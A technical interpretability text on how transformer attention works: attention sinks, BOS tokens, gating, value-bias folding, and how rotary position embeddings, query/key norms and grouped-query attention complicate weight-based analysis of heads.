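The argument uses an upper limit on how much changing one token can affect another token's final vector. To compute the limit, multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then add up the products. A path through three layers with weights of 0.2 contributes 0.008. If a sink takes 90% of the attention in each layer and reduces those weights to 0.02, the same path contributes 0.000008, a thousand times less.

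More layers and longer texts create more paths, so if this account is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction, although the three models differ in more than depth. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and changed only the length of the training texts. Almost no sinks formed when the texts were 128 tokens long, but they became common with longer texts. Validation losses were similar across the models.

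The intervention on Gemma 7B is harder to interpret. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they left out the start token. But leaving it out may also give the model input unlike its training data, and a malfunctioning model could be more sensitive for other reasons.

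Idle heads and over-mixing are compatible explanations, because a head that stays idle at a token helps the network limit over-mixing. Under both, the weight on the sink in an attention map measures how much the head reduces its update to the token.

### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the weights that produce the sink in GPT-2 small. Each query there includes a learned bias b_Q, so the score splits into two parts:

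`score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · k_j + b_Q · k_j`

The second part doesn't depend on i. In GPT-2 it is large for the first position, so every later position tends to attend there. The first layer's MLP gives that position's learned vector massive activations at three coordinates, and the key matrices map these coordinates onto the direction of b_Q.

The researchers tested each step by changing the model as it ran, on 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code:

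| Change | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| Swap the two positions' signals in the MLP's output | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position vectors there instead | 55.7% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |
| Delete the first token's own embedding | 56.1% |
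| Zero the key weights for the three coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The sink therefore depends on the position, not on which token is there. It also has other causes, since 45% of it remains without the query biases. If that test is repeated with folded weights, setting the folded bias to zero removes more than Ran-Milo and colleagues did, because folding adds LayerNorm's bias to b_Q.

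Llama has strong sinks even though it has neither query biases nor learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must produce sinks in different ways, and that a remedy aimed at one model's mechanism may fail in another. This is plausible, but they infer it from other researchers' reports of sinks in models that lack one of the components. Their own experiments cover only GPT-2 small, and they don't identify what replaces this circuit in other models.

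### Sinks further into the text

Some models form new sinks in the middle of a text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang et al., 2025) reports them in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. In DeepSeek-14B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model, the tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 of one text behaved normally up to layer 22, where an MLP rotated their vectors towards the first token's and made them far longer. Their keys and values, however, became shorter.

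Wong and colleagues call these secondary sinks. They last between 2 and 22 layers and draw considerable attention, though less than the first token. They appear where the first token's own sink is weakest, which suggests that they take over some of its role. Wong and colleagues tested 11 model families and list secondary sinks in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, QwQ and the mathematics versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. CodeLlama has none. Small base models had few or none, and the mathematics versions of Qwen2 had clearly more than the originals.

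These sinks could easily mislead someone who studies how a model reasons. Many heads in the upper half of the network attend to token 1120, which looks like evidence that the solution depends on that step, but sink tokens usually carry little meaning. Deleting the first column of the attention matrix doesn't help. Norm-weighted attention does, because the sinks' value vectors are short.

Wong and colleagues classify a token as a sink if its residual vector has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's at the same layer. This test also finds ordinary sinks outside the first position. DeepSeek-14B has sinks at the first three tokens, two of which belong to the chat template, and Llama 2 7B Chat has a second sink at the eleventh token of the example text.

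### With or without the start token

Many models expect a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of each text. Leaving it out can change the attention patterns completely, or hardly at all, depending on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues compared training methods in models of about 120 million parameters, counting the heads with a sink at the first token:

| BOS token in training | Test text | Heads with a sink | Loss |
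|---|---|---|---|
| none | with BOS | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| none | without BOS | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| before each document, attention within documents only | with BOS | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| before each document, attention within documents only | without BOS | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| always first in the context | with BOS | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| always first in the context | without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |

In the last case, the average probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 130, so an attention map from such a run reflects a broken model.

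If a model still works without a BOS token, the first real word becomes the sink. In the prompt "Paris is the capital of", every head that uses the first token as a sink would appear to attend to "Paris" specifically. The word's residual vector would probably also carry a massive activation that obscures its meaning. With a BOS token in front, "Paris" is an ordinary token, and attention to it is more likely to be informative.

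TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token by default, even for models trained without one. According to the documentation for its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge* module, it does this because attention heads tend to use the first position "as a resting state". The default applies when a user passes in text for analysis but not when the model generates text, because overriding the tokenizer's own setting during generation can lower the quality of the output. A researcher who generates an answer and then analyses it as a string may therefore analyse an input with an extra token at the start, which shifts every other position by one.

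### Learned sink scores and value biases

OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each head a learned number b that takes part in the softmax without belonging to any token:

`A_ij = exp(score_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(score_ik))`

This is equivalent to an invisible token with a score of b and a value of zero. The weights on the real tokens sum to less than one, and the invisible token gets the rest, p_i. Suppose b is 2 and there are two keys with scores of 0. Each gets a weight of 0.11, so p_i is 0.79 and the head is mostly idle. If one of the scores rises to 5, the two weights sum to 0.95 and p_i falls to 0.05.

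This makes attention maps easier to read because the weight missing from a row directly shows how much attention the head assigned to no token. Rescaling the rows to sum to one would erase that information, just as deleting the first column does in other models. The design makes a sink token unnecessary but doesn't rule one out, so the first column still needs checking.

The missing weight also breaks value-bias folding, a simplification that most models allow. If the values have a bias b_V, a head's output is:

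`Σ_j A_ij W_O (W_V x_j + b_V) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j + (Σ_j A_ij) · W_O b_V`

In an ordinary model, the attention weights sum to one, so the last term is the constant W_O b_V. One can add it to the output bias and drop b_V from the values without changing the model's output.

In gpt-oss, the weights sum to 1 − p_i, so the last term is (1 − p_i) · W_O b_V. The folded version always adds the full W_O b_V, which is too much by:

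`error of one head at position i = p_i · W_O b_V`

In the idle case above, the real head adds 21% of the bias term and the folded one adds 100%. Since p_i changes from token to token, no constant can fully correct this, though using the average of p_i would reduce the error. The exact solution is to leave the bias in the values.

TransformerLens's compatibility mode folds value biases by default, through the option `fold_value_biases`. For gpt-oss, it is safer to turn this option off, or at least to compare the logits before and after processing. The comparison would reveal the error because, unlike many mistakes in weight analysis, this one changes the model's output.

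Even where the folding is exact, it can distort norm-weighted attention. Suppose a sink in GPT-2 has a short value vector because W_V x_j and b_V nearly cancel. Folding moves b_V into the output bias and leaves only W_V x_j, which may be long and make the sink look like a major contributor. Norm-weighted attention should therefore use the original values, including their bias.

### Output gates

Qiu and colleagues let the model switch heads off directly. They multiply each head's output by a gate g_i, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the normalized residual vector at the query position:

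`head output at i = W_O (g_i ⊙ Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j), with g_i = sigmoid(W_g x_i)`

They compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over layers:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
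| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for each coordinate of each head | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values instead of the output | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| The same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Unable to fall below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, the first token's share of attention fell from 83% to 4%. The gate in the last row of the table has the same form and number of weights as the most successful one, but it can't shut off a head's output, and the sink remains almost intact. Heads evidently stop using a sink once they have another way to write nothing, which is good evidence for the idle account.

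The gated models are also evidence against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the gated and ungated models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). After Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Some way to limit the mixing may still be necessary, but it doesn't have to be a sink.

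Gating removes the bright sink column from the attention map, but the map is no better a guide to what the head passes on. In an ordinary model, a researcher can at least see from the sink that a head is idle. In a gated model, a head may put 0.8 of its attention on "Paris" while its gate is close to zero, so almost nothing reaches the residual stream. The attention pattern then has little effect on the loss, so training does little to shape it and it may not mean anything.

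The correction is to include the gate in the norm-weighted attention:

`A_ij · ‖W_O (g_i ⊙ W_V norm(x_j))‖`

A gate with one value per head only scales the head's output, so the OV circuit W_O W_V keeps its direction. A gate with a separate value for each coordinate changes the circuit to W_O D_i W_V, where D_i is the diagonal matrix of gate values at query position i. The head then has a different OV circuit at every query token, so no single product of weights describes what it copies.

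Gates may also leave some sinks in place. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated idle sinks but increased broadcasting sinks. Qiu and colleagues report that in the last layer of their language model, the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to single tokens. A bright column in a gated model's attention map is therefore less likely to be an idle sink than one in GPT-2, and deserves closer study.

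Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses such gates in its softmax attention layers, a quarter of the total. Its weight files store the gate weights as extra rows of the query projection, not as a separate matrix. This doubles the number of rows in the projection, from 4,096 to 8,192 for 16 heads of dimension 256.

Code that reads this matrix as W_Q will mix queries with gates. The rows alternate by head, with 256 for the first head's query, 256 for its gate, then the same for the second head. Taking the first 4,096 rows yields the queries and gates of the first eight heads and nothing from the other eight. Treating the matrix as 32 heads of 256 rows each makes every second "head" a gate, and the product of that gate with W_K looks like a valid QK circuit although the model never computes it. The matrix has to be split head by head before any analysis of where the heads attend.

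## Query-key analysis when positions are rotations

In GPT-2, one fixed matrix per head, W_QK, determines the attention scores, apart from biases. Models with RoPE rotate the queries and keys before multiplying them, so W_QK alone does not determine the scores.

### One matrix for each distance

RoPE splits a head's queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position i, it rotates pair t by the angle i·θ_t. The speeds θ_t range from 1 radian per token for the first pair to a tiny fraction of that for the last:

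`θ_t = base^(−2t/d_head), for t = 0, 1, …, d_head/2 − 1`

The base is 10,000 in Gemma 7B and 500,000 in Llama 3.

Let R_i be the matrix that performs all the rotations for position i. Undoing a rotation for position i and then applying one for position j leaves a rotation for j − i. Apart from the usual division by √d_head, the score is therefore:

`score(i, j) = (R_i W_Q x_i)ᵀ (R_j W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j`

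If Δ = i − j is the distance from the query back to the key, the head has a separate QK matrix for each distance:

`W_QK(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R_(−Δ) W_K`

The input norm's gain still folds exactly into the query-key matrix, giving D_g W_QK(Δ) D_g, because the gain acts outside the rotation. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so the OV circuit stays the same.

For a single pair with query (q₁, q₂) and key (k₁, k₂), multiplying out gives:

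`pair score = a · cos(Δθ) + b · sin(Δθ), with a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁`

The table shows three cases, all with the query (1, 0):

| Key | Speed (radians per token) | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 3 | Distance 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.99 | 0.56 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| (0.54, 0.84) | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | −0.42 | 1.00 |

The fast pair's score changes sharply with every change in distance, whereas the slow pair's score is almost the same at distances 0 and 1,000. The key in the last row matches best one token back, which is how a previous-token head can work. It matches almost as well at distance 1,000, because the extra 999 radians are very close to 159 full turns. A head can avoid such false matches by combining pairs that turn at different speeds.

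The ordinary product W_QᵀW_K contains only the a terms. In the last row, it gives a match of 0.54 and omits b = 0.84, the term that makes the head prefer the previous token.

### What a fixed matrix gets wrong

The ordinary W_QK equals W_QK(0), the matrix for a token attending to itself. Two tokens never share a position, so every entry for two different tokens in the token table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E describes a case that can't occur. These entries can still be good approximations if the head relies on slowly rotating pairs, but the table doesn't show whether it does.

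Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, showed how much analyzing only the fixed matrix can miss. He trained small two-layer models with a penalty that made W_QK almost perfectly symmetric. A symmetric matrix gives the same score when the query and key tokens swap roles, so that score doesn't depend on which token comes first. The rotary models still formed previous-token heads, through the b terms, and their preference for each distance was indistinguishable from that of unconstrained models.

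Singular vectors have the same limitation. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each of which matches one query direction with one key direction. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses SVD to look for several independent functions inside one head. Its QK matrix includes the biases but no rotation, so it suits GPT-2. For a rotary model, the SVD of this matrix would give the matches at distance 0. At other distances, the head still reads from the same parts of the stream, because W_Q and W_K don't change, but the matches between query and key directions do.

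Composition scores also depend on distance. They measure how strongly an earlier head can influence a later head's keys, usually by the size of W_QK W_OV relative to the sizes of the two matrices. Suppose the later head's query is always (1, 0), the earlier head's output produces the key (1, 0), and this pair of coordinates rotates by 1 radian per token. The size of the product is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and 0.99 at distance 3. Size omits the sign, so it doesn't show that the earlier head's output lowers the attention score at distance 3.

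A fixed composition score can still find real connections. Li used one on Pythia-410M, and it ranked the model's main previous-token head first among all earlier heads for each of three induction heads. Pythia-410M is a favourable case because it rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates.

Finally, RoPE restricts changes of basis inside a head. In GPT-2, one can multiply W_K by any invertible matrix A and compensate in W_Q without changing the product. With RoPE, the rotation sits between the two:

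`W_Qᵀ A⁻¹ R_(−Δ) A W_K`

The result equals the original at every distance only if A commutes with the rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that the only changes that meet this condition are one rotation and one rescaling within each pair of dimensions. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in A from 16,384 to 128.

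TransformerLens enforces this restriction. Its option `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` uses an SVD to rewrite each head's matrices in a tidier basis, and raises an error if the model has rotary embeddings. Analysts who write their own code don't have this check. They could, for example, swap a coordinate of a fast pair with one of a slow pair in both W_Q and W_K, which leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged but changes how the model attends.

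File formats create a similar risk. Meta's original Llama code pairs neighbouring coordinates, while Hugging Face's version pairs coordinate t with coordinate t + d_head/2 and reorders the stored rows to match. Both give the same W_QᵀW_K, so a script that uses the wrong pairing passes any check at distance 0 but fails at every other distance.

### Partial rotation and layers with different settings

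Some models rotate only part of each head, which splits the QK matrix in two:

`W_QK(Δ) = W_fixed + W_rotating(Δ)`

In Pythia-410M, 16 of each head's 64 coordinates rotate. One can analyse the other 48 exactly as in GPT-2, but computing the full attention score requires both parts. Muse Glimmer's global layers don't use RoPE, so a single W_QK gives the exact scores there, but it gives wrong scores in the local layers.

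Gemma 3 rotates queries and keys in every layer, but at different speeds in local and global layers. In the 27B model, local layers use a base of 10,000 and a window of 1,024 tokens. Global layers use a base of 1,000,000 and divide all positions by 8. Over 1,000 tokens, the coordinate pair at t = 32, halfway through the head's 64 pairs, turns by 10 radians in a local layer and 0.125 radians in a global one. The same coordinates are therefore much more sensitive to position in local layers than in global ones.

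The base alone doesn't always determine the rotation speeds. Llama 3.1 keeps Llama 3's base but slows the slowest pairs by a factor of 8. Analysts should read the speeds from the running model instead of recomputing them from the base.

### What fast and slow pairs do

*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how a trained model uses these speeds. It measures the average length of the query and key in each of the 128 pairs per head in Gemma 7B. The product of the two lengths is an upper limit on what the pair can contribute to a score.

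In every layer, the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions had the greatest average length. Fast pairs were prominent mainly in the first and last layers, in heads that attend by position alone. For example, one head in the first layer attends to the current token and another to the previous one. Slow pairs also tended to be longer in Llama 3.1 8B.

Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can attend to the current or previous token as sharply as desired, up to a given text length. For the current token, the head makes its queries and keys equal. For the previous token, it rotates the keys ahead by one step, as in the last row of the table above. The current-token head in the first layer fits this construction well, with scores of about 70–80% of the maximum that the vectors' lengths allow. The previous-token head fits much more loosely, with scores of only 18–45% of that maximum.

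Slow pairs suit heads that match meanings, because distance barely affects the scores these pairs contribute. The apostrophe head described in the previous section uses fast pairs to help find an apostrophe one token back, and a slow pair to attend to the start token when there isn't one. In that slow pair, ordinary tokens have nearly identical queries of about (−4.1, 11.3). The start token's key, (−2.5, 1.3), contributes +25 to the score, while ordinary keys of about (11.2, −3.5) contribute −85.

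The pair turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly a quarter turn over Gemma's 8,000-token context. At a distance of 8,000, the pair formula gives +21 for the start token and −106 for an ordinary token, so the mechanism works across the whole context. The fixed matrix couldn't have shown this. A quarter turn would reduce the contribution to zero if the vectors were perfectly aligned at distance 0, but they aren't. The mechanism would eventually fail in a much longer text. Barbero and colleagues prove that no head with a single rotating pair can attend reliably to a given token at every distance.

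Their evidence from Gemma 7B is descriptive, since they didn't disable any frequencies in the trained model. They did train 2-billion-parameter models from scratch with some of the pairs left unrotated. The table gives perplexity on held-out text:

| Pairs left unrotated | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
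| Slowest three quarters | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The slowest quarter of the pairs evidently doesn't need rotation, which fits the idea that heads use those pairs for meaning. But leaving the fastest quarter unrotated did little harm either, presumably because training can build positional heads from the remaining pairs. The differences are small and reported without any measure of variation between runs, so they are weak evidence about the role of each frequency.

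Li ran a more direct test on trained models by removing the b terms from one head at a time, which makes the score the same for equal distances forwards and backwards. He then measured the loss on repeated random sequences, a standard test of induction.

| Model | Most affected head | Rank among previous-token heads | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | layer 5, head 2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
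| Pythia-1.4B | layer 1, head 11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 14, head 26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In each model, 92–99% of the heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. The ablation is good causal evidence that particular previous-token heads need the b terms, but it doesn't separate fast pairs from slow ones because it removes the b terms at all speeds.

### Choosing distances and separating speeds

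The most direct repair is to compute W_QK(Δ) at the distances that matter. For a previous-token head, distance 1 may be enough. An induction head has to recognize a repeated token anywhere in the text, so analyzing it requires a range of distances. Each matrix is exact for its own distance, but interpolating between distances doesn't work when fast-rotating pairs of dimensions matter. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token scores −0.65 at distance 4 and −0.15 at distance 8, but 0.96 at distance 6.

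The number of distances is less of an obstacle than it seems, because all the matrices come from the same small set:

`W_QK(Δ) = Σ_t [cos(Δθ_t) · A_t + sin(Δθ_t) · B_t]`

The fixed matrices A_t and B_t produce the a and b terms of pair t. A fully rotated head with 64 pairs therefore has 128 such matrices, which together describe it exactly at every distance.

One can also group the pairs by speed and add up each group's scores. These sums add up exactly to the full score, but treating the slow group as a single fixed matrix is an approximation that gets worse as the text gets longer. In Llama 3 8B, 19 of the 64 pairs turn by less than 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, but only 8 do over 8,000 tokens. Even a turn of 0.1 radians can matter, because it reduces the a term by 0.5% but adds 10% of b, which may be much larger than a.

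Researchers can test any such calculation by rebuilding the model's scores from the weights and comparing them with the actual scores at several distances. Li's reconstruction matched to about one part in a million in 32-bit precision and to about 0.01 in the 16-bit format used for Llama.

### Moving the rotation into the tokens

Keeping track of many matrices makes an SVD awkward, since each distance has its own singular vectors. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this in a method called ACC++. They keep the ordinary W_QK and change the token vectors instead:

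`x̃_i = W_Q⁺ R_i W_Q x_i   (query side)`

`x̃_j = W_K⁺ R_j W_K x_j   (key side)`

`score(i, j) = x̃_iᵀ W_QK x̃_j`

Here W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, a matrix that maps any query or key to a stream vector. W_Q x̃_i then equals the rotated query exactly, so the score is exact too. Adding W_Q⁺ b_Q to the token vector before the rotation accounts for a bias in the same way.

The construction requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank, so that some stream vector exists for every possible query and key. For stable arithmetic, they must also be well conditioned, meaning that the ratio of their largest singular value to their smallest isn't too large. Franco and colleagues found that this ratio was below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

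ACC++ uses this matrix to explain why a head attends to a particular token on a particular prompt. It splits the stream vector into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto each singular direction of W_QK. It then ranks these pieces by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the explanation. Repeating the procedure on the components that produced them yields a circuit from a single run of the model.

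The method produces much smaller circuits than its predecessor, which needed a separate matrix for each relative position. On prompts that require Gemma 2 2B to choose the right name, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215, mainly because the method selects the pieces more precisely, not because of its new treatment of RoPE.

Moving the rotation into the tokens has a drawback that follows from the algebra. The transformed vectors depend on absolute positions, although the score depends only on the distance. Take a fast pair with query and key (1, 0), one token apart, and suppose the singular directions are the two coordinate axes:

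| Query and key positions | Contribution of first direction | Contribution of second direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.65 | −0.11 | 0.54 |

Adding a start token to the text would cause this shift. The head would attend as before, but an explanation based on singular directions could change. The effect is small for pairs that rotate slowly and does not occur in GPT-2.

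Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the pieces in words and tested whether the descriptions fitted better than chance. By this standard, 63% were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The percentages were lower in the two rotary models, but these also differ from GPT-2 in size, training data and many other respects, so the rotation may not be the reason.

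### Finding matches from activations

Another approach doesn't use the weight matrices at all. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the part of a head's queries and keys that represents a chosen feature, such as the category of a word:

1. Collect queries that ask for a category, such as fruit, from lists of mixed items.
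2. Average the matrix q kᵀ over keys that belong to the category.
3. Average it again over keys that don't.
4. Subtract the second average from the first and apply an SVD to the difference.

The leading singular vectors show which query directions match which key directions for this feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, one direction was enough for each of five categories. To test these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the key coordinates of two items within the resulting five-dimensional space. Attention moved from one item to the other far more than it did with a random five-dimensional space, though some stayed on the original item.

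In a second experiment, with prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", the heads matched the object's name, which took 9 or 10 dimensions, and its place in the list, which took 2 or 3. Exchanging both parts moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while exchanging random subspaces had almost no effect. The researchers repeated both experiments on Qwen3 4B.

The researcher must think of a feature before using the method to look for it. The method can also fail when a head represents several features in the same dimensions. In small attention heads trained on known features, it recovered the right number of dimensions only when the head had enough dimensions for all the features.

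Lee and colleagues don't specify whether they record the queries and keys before or after the rotation, which affects what the result means. Directions found from unrotated vectors describe matches at distance 0, while those found from rotated vectors reflect the distances in the sample, and fast-rotating pairs largely cancel out if positions vary widely. Only rotated vectors can account for the model's actual scores. In the box experiment, an object's place in the list also determines how far it is from the question, so with rotated keys, part of the "place in the list" feature could come from RoPE.

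### What the weights reveal without any text

Despite these problems, two studies from 2026 find that the weights of rotary models still contain clues about what a head does.

Li examined the eigenvalues of the ordinary W_QK in seven models. A matrix that only stretches vectors has real eigenvalues, and one that turns them has complex ones. His main measure is the share of the imaginary parts:

`D = Σ |imaginary part of λ| / Σ |λ|`

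For each model, he took the five strongest previous-token heads and ranked their D values among all the model's heads, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest):

| Model | Positions | Median rank of previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | penalty added to the score | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410M | RoPE on a quarter | 0.89 |
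| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE | 0.79 |

The separation is perfect, but with seven models there is a 1 in 35 probability of that happening by chance. Control matrices with the same singular values but random directions have a D of about 0.61, and the previous-token heads of the rotary models are close to that value. These heads rank high because training lowers D in most other heads. A head that had learned nothing would also have a high D, so a high D alone is not evidence of learned structure.

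Li also tested whether the link between D and previous-token heads comes from RoPE. Measures of the b terms accounted for much of the link in the rotary models, and the same calculation with invented pairs showed no effect in GPT-2, OPT or GPT-Neo. But when Li shuffled the true pairs in the Pythia models, the measures still accounted for 31–38% of the link. The correct pairs accounted for only marginally more in Pythia-410M, and the difference wasn't significant in Pythia-1.4B. D therefore seems to have more to do with which coordinates rotate than with how fast each one rotates.

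Bento compares the QK matrices at different distances, which the ordinary W_QK can't do. His measure, ρ, is the average relative change from distance 0:

`ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_QK(Δ) − W_QK(0)‖² / ‖W_QK(0)‖²`

The distances are powers of two up to the context length. If ρ is zero, position doesn't affect the head's scores at those distances, regardless of the text. A large ρ means only that the head could respond to position.

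Induction heads had a low ρ in all four models tested:

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Range of ρ that contains the top ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

This agrees with the idea that heads use slow pairs to match content. But ρ is only a first filter for finding induction heads. Mistral 7B has 1,024 heads, so taking the 30% with the lowest ρ leaves about 300 candidates, of which only ten are induction heads. Bento reports no ablations and no comparison with random weights, so the correlation is weaker evidence than Li's interventions.

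He also applied a context-extension method to only the half of Mistral's heads with the highest ρ. This raised perplexity on short texts from 7.6 to 12.9, compared with 19.4 when he applied it to all heads. Changing only half the heads would probably do less damage whichever half he chose, and he didn't test a random half.

### Biases on queries and keys

Query and key biases behave differently under RoPE. With biases b_Q and b_K, the score has four parts:

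| Part | Effect in GPT-2 (no rotation) | Effect with RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(−Δ) W_K x_j | matches the two tokens | the same, but depends on distance |
| b_Qᵀ R_(−Δ) W_K x_j | favours certain key tokens | the same, but depends on distance |
| x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(−Δ) b_K | none, because it is equal for all keys | lets the query token favour certain distances |
| b_Qᵀ R_(−Δ) b_K | none, because it is equal for all keys | favours certain distances in every text |

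In GPT-2, deleting the key bias therefore does not change the attention. With RoPE, the last two parts do affect it. If b_Q is (10, 0) and b_K is (5.4, 8.4) in a pair of dimensions that rotates by 1 radian per token, the last part adds 100 to the score of the previous token and 54 to that of the current one. The head would then have a strong preference for the previous token, and this preference would not appear in W_Q or W_K.

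Pythia and Qwen2.5 both combine biases with RoPE. Li leaves the biases out of his matrices, and Bento tests only models without biases. Ahmad and colleagues use a matrix that contains all four parts, but a rotary model would need a separate version of it for each distance.

### Norms on queries and keys

Qwen3 has no such biases, but it normalizes each query and key before rotating it. If D_q and D_k are the diagonal matrices of the two norms' gains, the score becomes:

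`score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ D_q R_(−Δ) D_k W_K x_j / (s_q(i) · s_k(j))`

`s_q(i) = rms(W_Q x_i) and s_k(j) = rms(W_K x_j)`

The numerator is still bilinear, meaning linear in each token's vector when the other is held fixed. It has one matrix per distance, as before, and the gains can be folded into W_Q and W_K. The denominator contains a factor for each token, and these factors can't be folded into any fixed matrix.

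The query's factor divides every score in a row by the same number, so it changes how concentrated the attention is but not which key scores highest. The key's factor can change the order. For the query (1, 0), the unnormalized keys (4, 4) and (2, 0) score 4 and 2. After an RMSNorm without a gain, the keys become (1, 1) and (1.41, 0), so the second key scores higher, and an analyst who looks only at the numerator would pick the wrong one.

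For attribution, one can freeze both factors, with the same limitations as for the final norm. The scale factor of the norm before attention is no longer a complication, because it multiplies the query and s_q equally and therefore cancels (ignoring ε).

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalize each head separately. OLMo 2 doesn't. In Hugging Face's code for the 7B model, the norm acts on the queries of all 32 heads as one vector of 4,096 numbers, before the model splits it into heads, and it treats the keys in the same way. All heads therefore share one factor per token:

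`s_k(j)² = average over all heads h of rms(W_K,h x_j)²`

This couples the heads. If all 32 keys at a token have the same length and one of them then triples in length, the shared factor rises by 12%, and the other 31 heads' scores for that token shrink by 11%, although their own keys haven't changed. Elhage and colleagues start from the premise that one can study each head of a layer alone, which holds for OLMo 2's attention scores only if the shared factors stay fixed.

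Because of this coupling, zeroing one head's rows in W_K also changes the attention patterns of all the other heads in the layer, so the measured effect isn't due to that head alone. Editing the key after the norm avoids this because the shared factor keeps its original value. None of the weight-based studies above includes a model with normalized queries and keys, so nobody has yet shown that D or ρ identifies the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 or OLMo 2.

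## Attention heads that share keys and values

OLMo 2's key norm couples the heads of a layer through one shared number per token. Grouped-query attention (GQA) couples heads more tightly, because all the query heads in a group share one key head and one value head. *PeekKV* (2026) notes that most open-weight models now use GQA, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen.

### Four queries for each key

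*GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) describes the design as a middle ground between ordinary attention and multi-query attention. Ordinary attention, as in GPT-2, has as many groups as query heads. Multi-query attention has only one group, so all queries search the same keys.

Ainslie and colleagues converted T5 XXL, an encoder-decoder model, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group of heads and then training for another 5% of the original number of steps. With eight groups, the average score on seven datasets was 47.1, compared with 47.2 for the original, and inference time fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. With one group, the score was 46.6 and the time was 0.24 seconds.

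Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all of dimension 128. Counting from zero, query heads 0 to 3 use key-value head 0, query heads 4 to 7 use key-value head 1, and so on. For a query head h in group g, the two circuits are:

`W_QK(h) = W_Q(h)ᵀ W_K(g)`

`W_OV(h) = W_O(h) W_V(g)`

RoPE adds a rotation between W_Q and W_K, which is the same for all four heads at a given distance.

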